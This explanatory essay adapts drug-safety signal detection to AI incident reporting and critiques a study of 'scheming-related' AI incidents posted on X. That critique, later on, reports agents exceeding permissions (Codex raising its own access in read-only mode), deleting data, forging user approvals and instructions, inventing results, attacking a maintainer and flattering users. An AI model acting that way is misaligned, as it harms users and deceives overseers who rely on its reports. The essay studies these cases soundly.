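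The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows how much this work narrows the list of potential signals. The EudraVigilance database holds reports on 17.9 million cases. In 2025 the agency's staff examined in detail 1,201 potential signals from routine screening of the database and from other sources such as medical journals. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. Roughly one in 36 of the potential signals examined by the agency's staff therefore reached the committee.

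By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new information for doctors and patients. Routine monitoring was enough for 12, and 21 were still under assessment. The remaining one, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal European review.

Drug companies added little when they searched the same database. In a pilot from 2018 to 2025, they sent regulators 61 signals from it. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

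The agency keeps a list of conditions usually caused by medicines, and reviewers look at reports of these whatever the ratio. An AI database could have a similar list of events, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server or switching off its own monitoring. One credible report of either would deserve an investigation without waiting for two more.

### Publicity, masking and chance

Publicity about a product doesn't necessarily distort its ratio, which is an advantage over counting reports. If news coverage doubled every kind of report about Model A, deletions would still make up 3% of them.

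But news stories are usually about a particular failure. Suppose Model A had eight deletion reports until a newspaper described one of them, which led 22 other users to report deletions they otherwise wouldn't have mentioned. The count would again be 30, and the PRR would rise from 1.2 to 4.5, even though the model was no more dangerous than before. This time all the reports would describe separate, real events, so removing duplicates wouldn't help.

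Publicity about one problem can hide another. If publicity led another 2,000 people to report that Model A's answers were politically biased, its 30 reports of deletions would be 1% of 3,000 reports instead of 3% of 1,000. The PRR would fall to 1.5, below the usual threshold.

Another product's failures can do the same, an effect drug researchers call masking. If a faulty Model B adds 1,000 reports to the original database, 600 of them about deletions, the share of the other models' reports that involve deletions rises from 0.67% to 6.6%, and Model A's PRR falls from 4.5 to 0.45. Model A then looks safer than average, although nothing about it has changed. An analyst who notices this can correct it by leaving out Model B.

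Agencies make so many comparisons that some will produce false alerts by chance. A database with 50 models and 200 kinds of event has 10,000 combinations. Even if no model were unusual, about 2.5% of the intervals would lie entirely above 1, producing about 250 false alerts.

The muscle-breakdown study used the strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies the probability of each result by the number of comparisons. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan, used a milder one that limits the expected share of alerts that are false. *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?* (Scotti, Romio and colleagues, 2015) examined whether to correct at all, using diabetes drugs as its example. The argument against correcting is that a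 false alert takes up some of a reviewer's time, while missing a real problem may lead to deaths, and this is a good argument as long as the agency has enough reviewers.

Model A's result would pass even the strictest correction, because multiplying the probability of getting it by chance by 10,000 still gives only about one in a billion. But the calculation assumes that all 30 reports are independent, so it doesn't account for copied stories.

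### Chatbots that can't delete files

Model A may also stand out because of what people use it for. A chatbot without file access can't delete files, and most of the other 9,000 reports might be about such chatbots. Suppose only 2,000 of those reports concern agents that can edit files, and these include all 60 deletions. Deletions then make up 3% of those 2,000 reports, the same share as for Model A, so the PRR is 1.

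Drug researchers face this problem whenever a medicine's users are already ill. People who take heart drugs have more heart attacks than people who take hay fever tablets, whether or not the drugs cause any. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* describes a pilot study that tried to reduce this problem by comparing each of four drugs only with others for the same area of medicine. The European Medicines Agency reports that analysing groups such as age bands or regions separately works better than analysing a large international database as a whole, though small databases may not benefit.

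A narrower comparison can hide a danger that all the products share. If every agent deletes files far too often, none of them stands out. The agency suggests analysing the whole database alongside the subgroups, which would help here. Deletions would make up a much larger share of reports about agents than of reports about chatbots, so an editor would at least know where to look.

Comparing Model A only with other agents is still unfair. Companies may use the most capable agent to move an entire database and a weaker one to tidy a folder. The more capable agent could then have more deletions because its work was riskier. An analyst would need to know the task and the agent's permissions to tell whether the agent or the work explains the difference, and incident reports often omit both.

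For some events, comparing products by their share of reports is of little use. The European Medicines Agency advises against comparing drugs on reports of misuse or medication errors, because the circumstances depend on the drug. Deepfake fraud is similar. An image generator will have a larger share of such reports than a coding assistant simply because it makes images.

### Three things the AI databases lack

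Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues write that incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage, and that studying many incidents together requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Disproportionality analysis requires thousands of reports, spread across many products, that name each kind of event consistently and identify the exact product.

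Drug regulators code reactions with MedDRA, a medical dictionary that groups specific terms under broader ones. They have found its second most detailed level works well for screening. An AI database would need a similar dictionary, and inconsistent labels could badly distort its results. If editors had filed half of the other models' 60 deletions under "data loss", Model A's PRR would double from 4.5 to 9.

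The taxonomies on the AI Incident Database (AIID) are a start, but by 2024 annotators had applied two of the main ones to only about a quarter of its incidents. The MIT tracker applies the same labels to every incident, but those labels describe broad causes and areas of risk. The Agent Incident Registry records how each failure happened, which is closer to what the method needs, but it has only 487 records.

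Product names are a harder problem, because journalists often name a company or chatbot without giving the model version. An app built on Model A might not mention Model A. The app's deletions would then count among the other models' reports and make Model A look better.

There are also too few reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the AIID's incidents by the organisation that deployed the system. Of roughly 650 incidents, Tesla had 39, Google 28 and OpenAI 20, and the deployer was unknown in 23. In an invented example, if three of OpenAI's 20 incidents and 30 of the other 630 were of the same kind, the PRR would be 3.2 and chi-squared 4.2. With three cases, this would just pass all of Evans and colleagues' tests. If an editor merged two of the three, leaving only two cases, there would be no signal. The database has grown since, but dividing each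 company's incidents by model and version would leave most groups with few or no incidents.

The OECD's monitor seems large enough, with almost 19,000 entries, but some of those entries are repeated coverage, as the ones on chatbots and self-harm showed.

By a rough calculation, if a kind of failure makes up 1% of reports, a typical version needs 300 reports before we would expect three about that failure. Fifty versions would need 15,000 in total, not counting duplicates. Developers' feedback buttons may well bring in that many. However, developers know how much people use each version, so they could calculate failure rates directly and wouldn't need disproportionality. The method would be more useful to a consumer agency that receives complaints about every company's products and has no usage figures.

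Such an agency would also need to test the method on its own reports, as the European Medicines Agency recommends for drugs. The test would need a list of confirmed faults and a list of controls, like the one Harpaz and colleagues used. California's collision records, which Abraham and colleagues used to check the AIID, could supply part of such a list for self-driving cars. For chatbots and agents, somebody would have to compile one, perhaps from faults that companies had acknowledged and fixed.

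### When the product changes overnight

Routine drug screening is based on the assumption that a drug's side effects stay the same over time. The European Medicines Agency recognises exceptions, such as a manufacturing fault or a new way of using the drug, and suggests watching for sudden changes in the number of reports or in the ratios. Changes to the product itself are normal for AI models, and a company can update a model without renaming it or telling users.

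Suppose that an ordinary seven of Model A's first 1,000 reports described deletions. Then an update goes wrong, and five of the next 50 reports describe them. The PRR for those 50 alone is 15, but the PRR for the whole record rises only from about 1.05 to 1.7, which is too low for an alert. The longer a model has been on sale, the more its old reports dilute the new ones.

Recording the version would solve much of this. If all 30 deletions in the original example came from one version with 100 reports, that version's PRR would be 45, and an engineer would know which update to examine. Without version numbers, analysts could divide the reports by date, but they would need the date of each event, because the model may have had several more updates by the time a report arrives.

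### Working with partial knowledge of exposure

Outsiders sometimes know a little about exposure, which lets them do better than comparing shares of reports. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and checking which grew faster. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. If no single source has the figures, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. If even experts can't agree on a range narrower than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to give an answer.

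The result falls into one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

In the chatbot example, conversations about suicide grew faster than harmful responses did. These rules therefore classify the problem as "mitigating", even though there were about 1.6 million more harmful responses in the second year. The label describes the chatbots fairly, but it would mislead a health official who read nothing else about the number of harmful responses.

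The estimated fall in harm per conversation is also less certain than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues provide a way to simulate errors in the estimates. If each of the four figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were unrelated, there would be about a 20% chance that harm per conversation had risen.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to disproportionality analysis. It compares each group's share of the complaints about a single system, such as a lender's algorithm, with the group's share of all the people the system dealt with. In a hypothetical case where people over 60 make 20% of loan applications and 35% of complaints, they are over-represented among complaints by a factor of 1.75.

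Older applicants might complain more readily. But if they make at most 25% more complaints per harmful decision than the average applicant, the system must be harming them at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 / 1.25). Dai and colleagues can't measure that 25% from the complaints, so someone has to estimate or assume it. Their test also lets an analyst check the data after every new complaint without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm, whereas that risk grows with each month of ordinary screening.

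On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the test needed only a fraction of the data to find groups that researchers already knew suffered more harm. Dai and colleagues deliberately exclude collections such as the AIID, which mostly record notable one-off events instead of many people's experiences of one system.

The same test could compare versions of an AI model. A developer would need to publish only each version's share of a task, such as editing files, and could keep the total secret. If a new version handled 20% of those tasks but accounted for 60% of the deletion reports, its share of the reports would be three times its share of the tasks. Users may well report more of a new version's failures in its first weeks, but they would have to report them three times as readily as average to explain the whole difference.

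## AI misbehaviour found in posts that users share

Someone whose AI agent has deleted the wrong folder is more likely to post a screenshot on X than to fill in an incident form. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) treated such posts as unsolicited incident reports. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the study was the prototype for its Loss of Control Observatory. The UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the study.

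They counted 698 incidents in five months, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. The individual cases are useful evidence of what AI agents sometimes do, but the rise is much weaker evidence that agents are behaving worse.

### What the study counts as scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers. The pursuit is covert if the system hides its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight.

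The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a much broader category than scheming. An incident qualifies if it shows either misalignment or covertness. Examples include an agent that openly ignores an order to leave a file alone and one that falsely says it has finished a task. The researchers say it is hard to establish scheming conclusively in any single case.

They went to X because laboratory tests have well-known weaknesses. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or the test scenario may effectively prompt it to misbehave. Tests also can't show how often misbehaviour happens in ordinary use. The news-based databases don't fill this gap, because a technical failure that injures nobody rarely makes the news.

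### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained a term suggesting scheming or alarm, such as "without permission" or "yikes".

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
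| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 posts |
| Matching of posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The first model was told to keep anything borderline. The second, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and was told to be strict. It was supposed to give a zero to any post without a transcript, and to reject or heavily mark down ordinary errors, jokes, complaints about political bias and behaviour users had deliberately provoked. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than a mundane one, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour may be minor, or the post may not be fully credible.

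Software then grouped posts with similar wording, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. Next, it merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690. A final review of every group with three or more posts raised the number to 698.

The review corrected some mistakes, such as the software merging six posts about Claude deleting data into one incident. The posts came from six users who had lost different things, including a set of bookmarks and a Downloads folder. However, the software had correctly treated 112 posts about Summer Yue's emails as one incident.

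The review also introduced mistakes. It split five posts about Replit's coding agent into five incidents, although the paper's appendix describes one as a later report of the same database deletion, another as a follow-up about the same wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion appears to be the one from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this "manual review", so the model that scored the posts also helped decide which ones described the same event.

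Three extra incidents out of 698 matter less than how little evidence there is for most of the others. Nine widely shared stories account for 161 of the 895 posts, which leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents. So at least 644 incidents, or 92% of the total, rest on a single post.

### What the incidents look like

About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest passing score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. According to the model's instructions, scores of 7 to 9 should reliably indicate trends when aggregated, but the headline figures include all scores from 5 upwards.

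In the incident that scored 8, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not include a request for anything like this.

Most of the published examples are less elaborate and involve coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its written reasoning, then raised its own permissions and saved a file. In another case, Claude wrote a message approving the launch of a website, launched it, deleted files in the process, then told the user that they had given the approval.

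Some users suffered serious losses. In one case, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a company's entire online infrastructure, along with two and a half years of student submissions. But most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and the researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

### How many of the 895 are false alarms

To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.70 out of a possible 1, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The researchers averaged each pair of scores, or had the experts discuss any pair more than two points apart, and compared nine models' scores with the results. Opus 4.6 came closest, at 0.77. It was also the most consistent across three scorings of the same post.

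That is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how many of the 895 posts that passed are false alarms. They are only 0.5% of the 183,420 posts that the second model read, so even a tiny error rate matters. Wrongly passing 1% of irrelevant posts would have produced about 1,800 false alarms, twice the number of posts that passed, so the true rate must be lower. At a rate of 0.25%, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms, or roughly half, while at 0.05% only about 90 would be.

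A test on 52 posts can't distinguish between these rates. If all 52 had been irrelevant, a model that wrongly passes 5% of irrelevant posts would still have rejected every one about 7% of the time. The actual test was even less informative, because the researchers chose the posts by hand and included examples of each behaviour they were looking for. They also picked Opus 4.6 because it did best on these posts, so its score is probably slightly higher than it would be on new ones.

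Two people who hadn't seen the model's scores could settle the question with little effort by reading 200 of the 895 posts that passed, chosen at random and mixed with some that the model had rejected. This would show what share of the passing posts deserved to pass, to within about seven percentage points. Estimating how many genuine incidents the model missed would take a much larger sample, because they are presumably rare among the rejected posts.

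### Genuine transcripts and missing context

A post can be scored correctly and still be untrue. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider four ways this could happen: the user faked the screenshot, exaggerated what happened, mistook an ordinary error for scheming, or presented the result of an experiment as an everyday event. Their main defence against all four is to instruct the scoring model to mark down implausible or unclear posts.

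This probably removes many jokes and hoaxes, but a careful forgery would look just like a real screenshot. The model also didn't always follow its instructions. One published example, about an agent that uploaded malicious software packages, has no transcript, so it should have scored zero. The researchers kept it because it seemed to be a genuine email exchange with an expert.

They consider shared chat links more reliable than screenshots because users can't doctor them. But most of the interesting cases happen in coding tools, which chat links can't cover. The scoring model records which kind of evidence each post contains, so the Observatory could publish separate counts for links and screenshots.

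The researchers defend their use of unverified posts by comparing their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which can't confirm every patient's account either. The comparison is partly fair, since both involve looking for patterns across many uncertain reports.

Patients send Yellow Cards to a regulator, which can reply with questions, whereas people who post on X are writing for an audience. A post saying that a chatbot "lied for seven hours" will attract more attention than one saying that it misread a file path. The researchers mention contacting the people who posted as a possible further check, which would be worth doing at least for the 30 incidents that scored 7 or more.

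### Ordinary errors described in human terms

Even a complete and genuine transcript may not show whether an agent was scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. An agent that deletes a file against instructions may have been pursuing a different goal, or it may have misunderstood the instructions or lost track of them during a long task.

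In one of the paper's examples, the AI tool seems to have simply made a mistake. A user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. According to the paper, the tool "misinterpreted" the request. This is a serious failure, but nothing in the description suggests that the tool was hiding anything or pursuing a goal its user didn't share.

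Other examples rely on what the system said when its user confronted it. One coding agent replied that it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". Another system, which had recommended a design that kept it in charge, cited a "control bias". These apparent confessions deserve at least as much suspicion as the reasoning a model writes while it works, because a language model asked why it lied will usually produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason had anything to do with what it did.

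The approvals that agents write for themselves are harder to classify. In August 2026 the Observatory gave more examples, including an agent that invented an instruction to delete a directory of source code, imitating its user's writing style, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). This apparent forgery could have been an accident. Language models produce text by continuing what came before, and they sometimes continue a conversation by writing the other person's next message. A model that did this by accident and then treated the message as real would leave much the same transcript, and delete the same code, as one that forged the message on purpose.

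Two cases are stronger evidence of misalignment because neither looks like a simple failure to notice a rule. In the Codex case, the system stated the restriction before breaking it. In the other, an agent found that it couldn't delete files one way and used another that nobody had blocked. These cases still don't show a lasting hidden goal, since an agent trained to finish tasks might treat any restriction as an obstacle.

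The researchers cite *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues of laboratory work on scheming, which compares the field to earlier attempts to teach apes language. One of its criticisms is that researchers collected striking anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses. Posts on X don't come from artificial laboratory settings, but they are even more anecdotal.

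Shaffer Shane and colleagues have two reasonable replies. They instruct their scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and they expect incompetence to become a less convincing excuse as models improve. I find the second only partly persuasive, because people give better agents longer and harder tasks, which create new opportunities for mistakes.

Experiments could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could recreate the Codex case many times, with and without a task that required saving a file. A confused agent should break the rule about equally often in both versions. If the agent broke the rule only when the rule blocked its task, and hid the violation only when somebody was going to check, confusion would be a poor explanation. Researchers can use the posts to choose which situations to recreate.

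The remedy depends on whether an agent deleted a company's database by mistake or while trying to get around its restrictions. Clearer instructions and a confirmation step before deletion would prevent many mistakes, but an agent trying to get around its restrictions might get around the confirmation step too.

### Four explanations for the rise

The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,449, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. The researchers' statistical tests show convincingly that the rise in incidents wasn't due to chance and was faster than the growth in talk about AI. They estimate that incidents grew by about 47% a month, and their estimates imply a rate of roughly 27% after allowing for the growth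 in talk about AI.

False alarms alone probably can't explain the rise either. The 65 incidents in the first month were about 0.2% of the screened posts. Even if all 65 were false alarms, the same error rate would have produced only about 112 false alarms in the last month. But the error rate might have risen if newer posts contained more long, confusing logs from coding agents, which the model could mistake for scheming.

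That leaves at least four explanations, and more than one may be right.

Agents may have become more likely to misbehave on any given task, but the data don't measure behaviour per task. This explanation would worry safety researchers most, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did release new models during the study period.

People may also have used agents much more. OpenClaw, which features in several of the best-known incidents, came out in November 2025, so nobody could have posted about it in the first month. Neither of the study's two comparison figures measures agent use, and people can give AI access to many more of their files while talking about it only slightly more than before.

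A third possibility is that users became more willing to post. The story of Yue's emails spread in the last month of the study, and it may have encouraged people with similar experiences to share them, much as television coverage encouraged reports about Eltroxin in New Zealand. Comparing the growth in incidents with the growth in screened posts controls for a general increase in complaints, but not for a burst of interest in disobedient agents. The Observatory could test this by comparing the number of incidents per day just before and just after the story broke.

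Finally, the posts may have contained better evidence. A post needs a transcript to pass screening, and coding agents produce a written record that is easy to screenshot. If users began sharing screenshots of failures instead of describing them, more posts would pass even if failures were no more common. The share of screened posts that passed tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but either better evidence or worse AI behaviour could explain the rise.

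Modest changes could combine to produce the whole increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the use of agents doubled, users became 1.5 times as likely to post about a failure, and a post became 1.6 times as likely to include a good transcript:

2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 4.8

That is almost exactly the increase the study found, with no change in how often agents misbehave.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting or changes in the models' tendencies could each explain the rise, and that they can't reliably track those tendencies over time. However, their summary describes a 4.9-fold increase in "real-world incidents", where "reported incidents" would have been more accurate.

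The study covers only posts on X, which adds further uncertainty. The site's users include many software developers and AI enthusiasts, and the search terms are in English, so the results provide a lot of information about coding agents but little about AI in hospitals or schools. Many developers also can't post their employers' logs. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, though they can't say by how much. This is probably right, but it doesn't help explain the trend.

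### A doubling in July, after a fall

The Observatory has kept counting cases since the study ended. In late August 2026 it shared new figures with the *Guardian*, and the story spread widely. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July. Sina gave the exact numbers as 158 in June and 306 in July, an increase of 94%.

The headlines left out that the rate of incidents had roughly halved between March and June. The Observatory's previous peak was an average of 10.5 incidents a day in March, and its June total works out at 5.3 a day. In the 30 days to 7 August the average was 11.3 a day, a record but only 8% above the March peak.

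It seems unlikely that agents became half as prone to misbehave in the spring and then twice as prone in July. Changes in public attention, in how people used agents or in the Observatory's methods could more easily produce swings of that size. The small difference between the two peaks is also ambiguous. If the use of agents has grown by more than 8% since March, which seems very likely, reported incidents per task have fallen. Agents may have become more reliable, or users may have stopped finding agents' failures worth posting about.

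The Observatory cautions that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). The Observatory also found that a growing share of cases had more serious consequences. A general increase in posting wouldn't explain this increase in severity, but it could happen if people had begun to trust agents with more important files or to post only about the worst failures.

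The phrase "loss of control" also sounds more serious than most of these cases. The study reserves it for situations in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI deleting a folder that the user can restore from a backup does not meet that definition. The Observatory says most of the incidents it records have not caused serious harm.

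The July figure also appears in the OECD's incident monitor, where the entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) treats the news story about 300 incidents as an incident in its own right. Citing both sources as evidence of a surge would mean citing the Observatory twice.

Still, the Observatory finds many cases that the older databases don't. Atherton reported that the AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 incidents from May to July, and the Observatory counted about twice that many cases in July alone. This shows that users publish a good deal of evidence about AI agents that never becomes a news story. Because the two have different rules for what to include, the gap doesn't measure how many incidents the AIID should have recorded but missed.

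Companies appear to know about far more incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a September Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The definitions probably differ from the Observatory's, so dividing the Observatory's count by this one wouldn't give a reporting rate.

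The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes such monitoring, with privacy protections, for both the models that developers use internally and those their customers use. In the meantime, a developer could, with users' permission, check a sample of the Observatory's cases against its logs and publish how many of the screenshots were genuine.

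## How early reports reveal a new danger

A screenshot of a misbehaving AI agent is most useful as a warning if someone acts on it before many other people have the same problem. Health officials have stopped giving vaccines after a handful of reports. But a painkiller that may have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks stayed on the market for more than five years, and pilots reported close calls with helicopters near Washington for over a decade before 67 people died in a collision there. AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 also took very different amounts of time to discover, from a fault that users noticed within days to one that nobody found for seven months.

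### Fifteen bowel obstructions and six blood clots

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction. On 16 July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

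Fifteen cases was surprisingly few. The CDC explained in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and that 14 to 16 of them would have developed the obstruction within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had only 11 such cases from that period. But the CDC knew that doctors don't report every case, and if VAERS had received half of them, the true number would have been 22. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose.

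Officials also had a reason to watch for this side effect. In trials before the vaccine was licensed, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 others, too few cases to prove anything. In a 2001 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Trudy Murphy and colleagues compared infants with and without the obstruction and found that the risk was about 20 times higher from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, with the sharpest increase in the first week. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. The 15 reports couldn't have established that, but they gave the CDC reason to pause vaccination and measure the risk.

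On 13 April 2021, six reports led the CDC and the FDA to recommend a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, which Americans had begun receiving in early March. The patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Nearly seven million people had received the vaccine, so there was less than one reported case per million. But clots are strange in someone with few platelets, so a doctor who saw a case was unlikely to think it routine.

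Doctors also knew what to look for. European regulators had spent March investigating the same combination in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, and had listed it as a very rare side effect six days before the American pause. The warning was immediately useful because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. When the pause ended ten days later, officials knew of 15 cases. Publicity probably helped them find some of the additional cases, so stimulated reporting can sometimes be useful.

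### Heart attacks that looked ordinary

Merck sold the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* (2005) that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The drug did far more harm than either vaccine, yet individual reports gave little warning.

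In the trial that led to the withdrawal, people taking rofecoxib had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for people taking a placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen one such event about every 16 months, instead of about every 31 months. Hardly any doctor could have noticed that difference, especially since many of the patients were at an age when heart attacks are common and the extra risk in this trial became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment.

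The trial revealed the danger because it compared two similar groups. An earlier trial, published in 2000, had found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart.

A chatbot that made depression slightly worse in millions of users would probably go unnoticed. Depression is common, and it can worsen over months for many reasons. Even a large increase in incident reports would leave the cause unclear, so researchers would need an experiment, or company data comparing similar users who used the chatbot different amounts.

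Statistics can find some side effects before regulators notice them. In *Validation of Statistical Signal Detection Procedures in EudraVigilance Post-Authorization Data*, Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues (2010) took side effects that European regulators had already confirmed and compared the date when regulators first raised each one with the date when disproportionality statistics would have flagged it. For a large share of them, the statistics would have given a significantly earlier warning. Alvarez and colleagues recommended using the method to supplement other kinds of monitoring.

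The potential gain is real, but the comparison makes it look easier to achieve than it is. The researchers started with confirmed side effects, so they left out the time staff would have spent on false alarms. An earlier flag also saves time only if someone takes it seriously on the day it appears.

### Thirteen close passes a day

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Six weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what it had found in existing records.

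Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases, roughly one every two weeks, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Voluntary reports and FAA data from 2011 to 2024 showed that at least once a month, a plane's collision-avoidance system had told its pilots to take evasive action because of a helicopter.

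The NTSB also found that a helicopter at the highest altitude permitted on its route could pass only about 75 feet below a plane landing on one of the runways. It urged the FAA to close that part of the route whenever planes were using that runway. In January 2026 it concluded that the probable cause of the collision included the FAA's decision to put the route so close to the runway's approach path. It also blamed the FAA for failing to review its routes and data regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

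Pilots had reported the danger, and once investigators had a reason to look, the records let them describe it within six weeks. Close calls were so frequent that they may even have seemed normal. After a thousand days without a collision, despite about 13 close passes a day, it would be easy to conclude that the arrangement was safe.

Reports gave an early warning about the two vaccines because the harm was rare and distinctive and appeared soon after the dose, doctors could recognise it, and officials who could stop the vaccinations read the reports. Heart attacks from rofecoxib were common, looked like any other heart attack and often came late. Near Washington, pilots recognised the danger at once, but the people who could have moved the helicopters didn't act.

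### How long three reports take

A simple formula gives the average wait for a warning:

days = reports needed / (daily uses × event rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting)

Here is an invented case. People use an AI agent 100 million times a day, and it deletes the wrong file once in every million uses. One affected user in ten notices, and 1% of those who notice report it. An editor will investigate after three reports:

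3 / (100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.10 × 0.01) = 3 / 0.1 = 30 days

By then the agent will have deleted about 3,000 files. The wait also depends on luck. There is a 17% chance that the third report arrives within two weeks, and a 6% chance that it takes more than two months.

A report button inside the app might lead 10% of the people who notice the deletion to report it, which would cut the wait to three days. If the app had only a million uses a day and the original reporting rate, three reports would take 3,000 days, or about eight years. A niche product can therefore be as dangerous per use as a popular one without anyone outside the company finding out.

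People can't report a harm until it becomes visible, so a harm that takes 18 months to appear adds 18 months to the time needed to detect it. By then the company may have replaced the model several times. Reporting delays, such as the 170-day average for self-driving incidents, add more time.

Three reports are enough only if the failure is distinctive. If unrelated causes already produce about 100 similar reports a month, chance alone would make the monthly count vary by about 10, so nobody would notice three more. Someone looking for an effect like rofecoxib's would need far more reports and would still have to rule out other explanations for the increase.

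If users can't see a behaviour at all, they will never report it, no matter how many users or report buttons are added. An agent that deletes a file and says so will eventually be reported, but one that quietly leaves a security hole in a program may not be until someone exploits the hole. Even then, the victim may never learn that an AI wrote the code.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The new version flattered users excessively, and over the weekend users posted screenshots of it praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

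Almost every factor in the formula made fast discovery more likely. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, the flattery appeared in many conversations, and anyone could see it in the text. If just one user in 100,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 5,000 complaints in a week, and people could have connected them without a database.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that a few expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before its release. But the release tests looked good, though none specifically measured flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

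User feedback may have contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it noted that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers. People could therefore give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and then complain on X that ChatGPT had become too flattering. A feedback button that records only whether users like an answer can miss this kind of fault, even with millions of ratings.

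Milder flattery would probably have lasted longer. If the model had flattered only people who seemed lonely, most users would never have seen it, and many of those who did might have welcomed it.

### Who noticed the agents first

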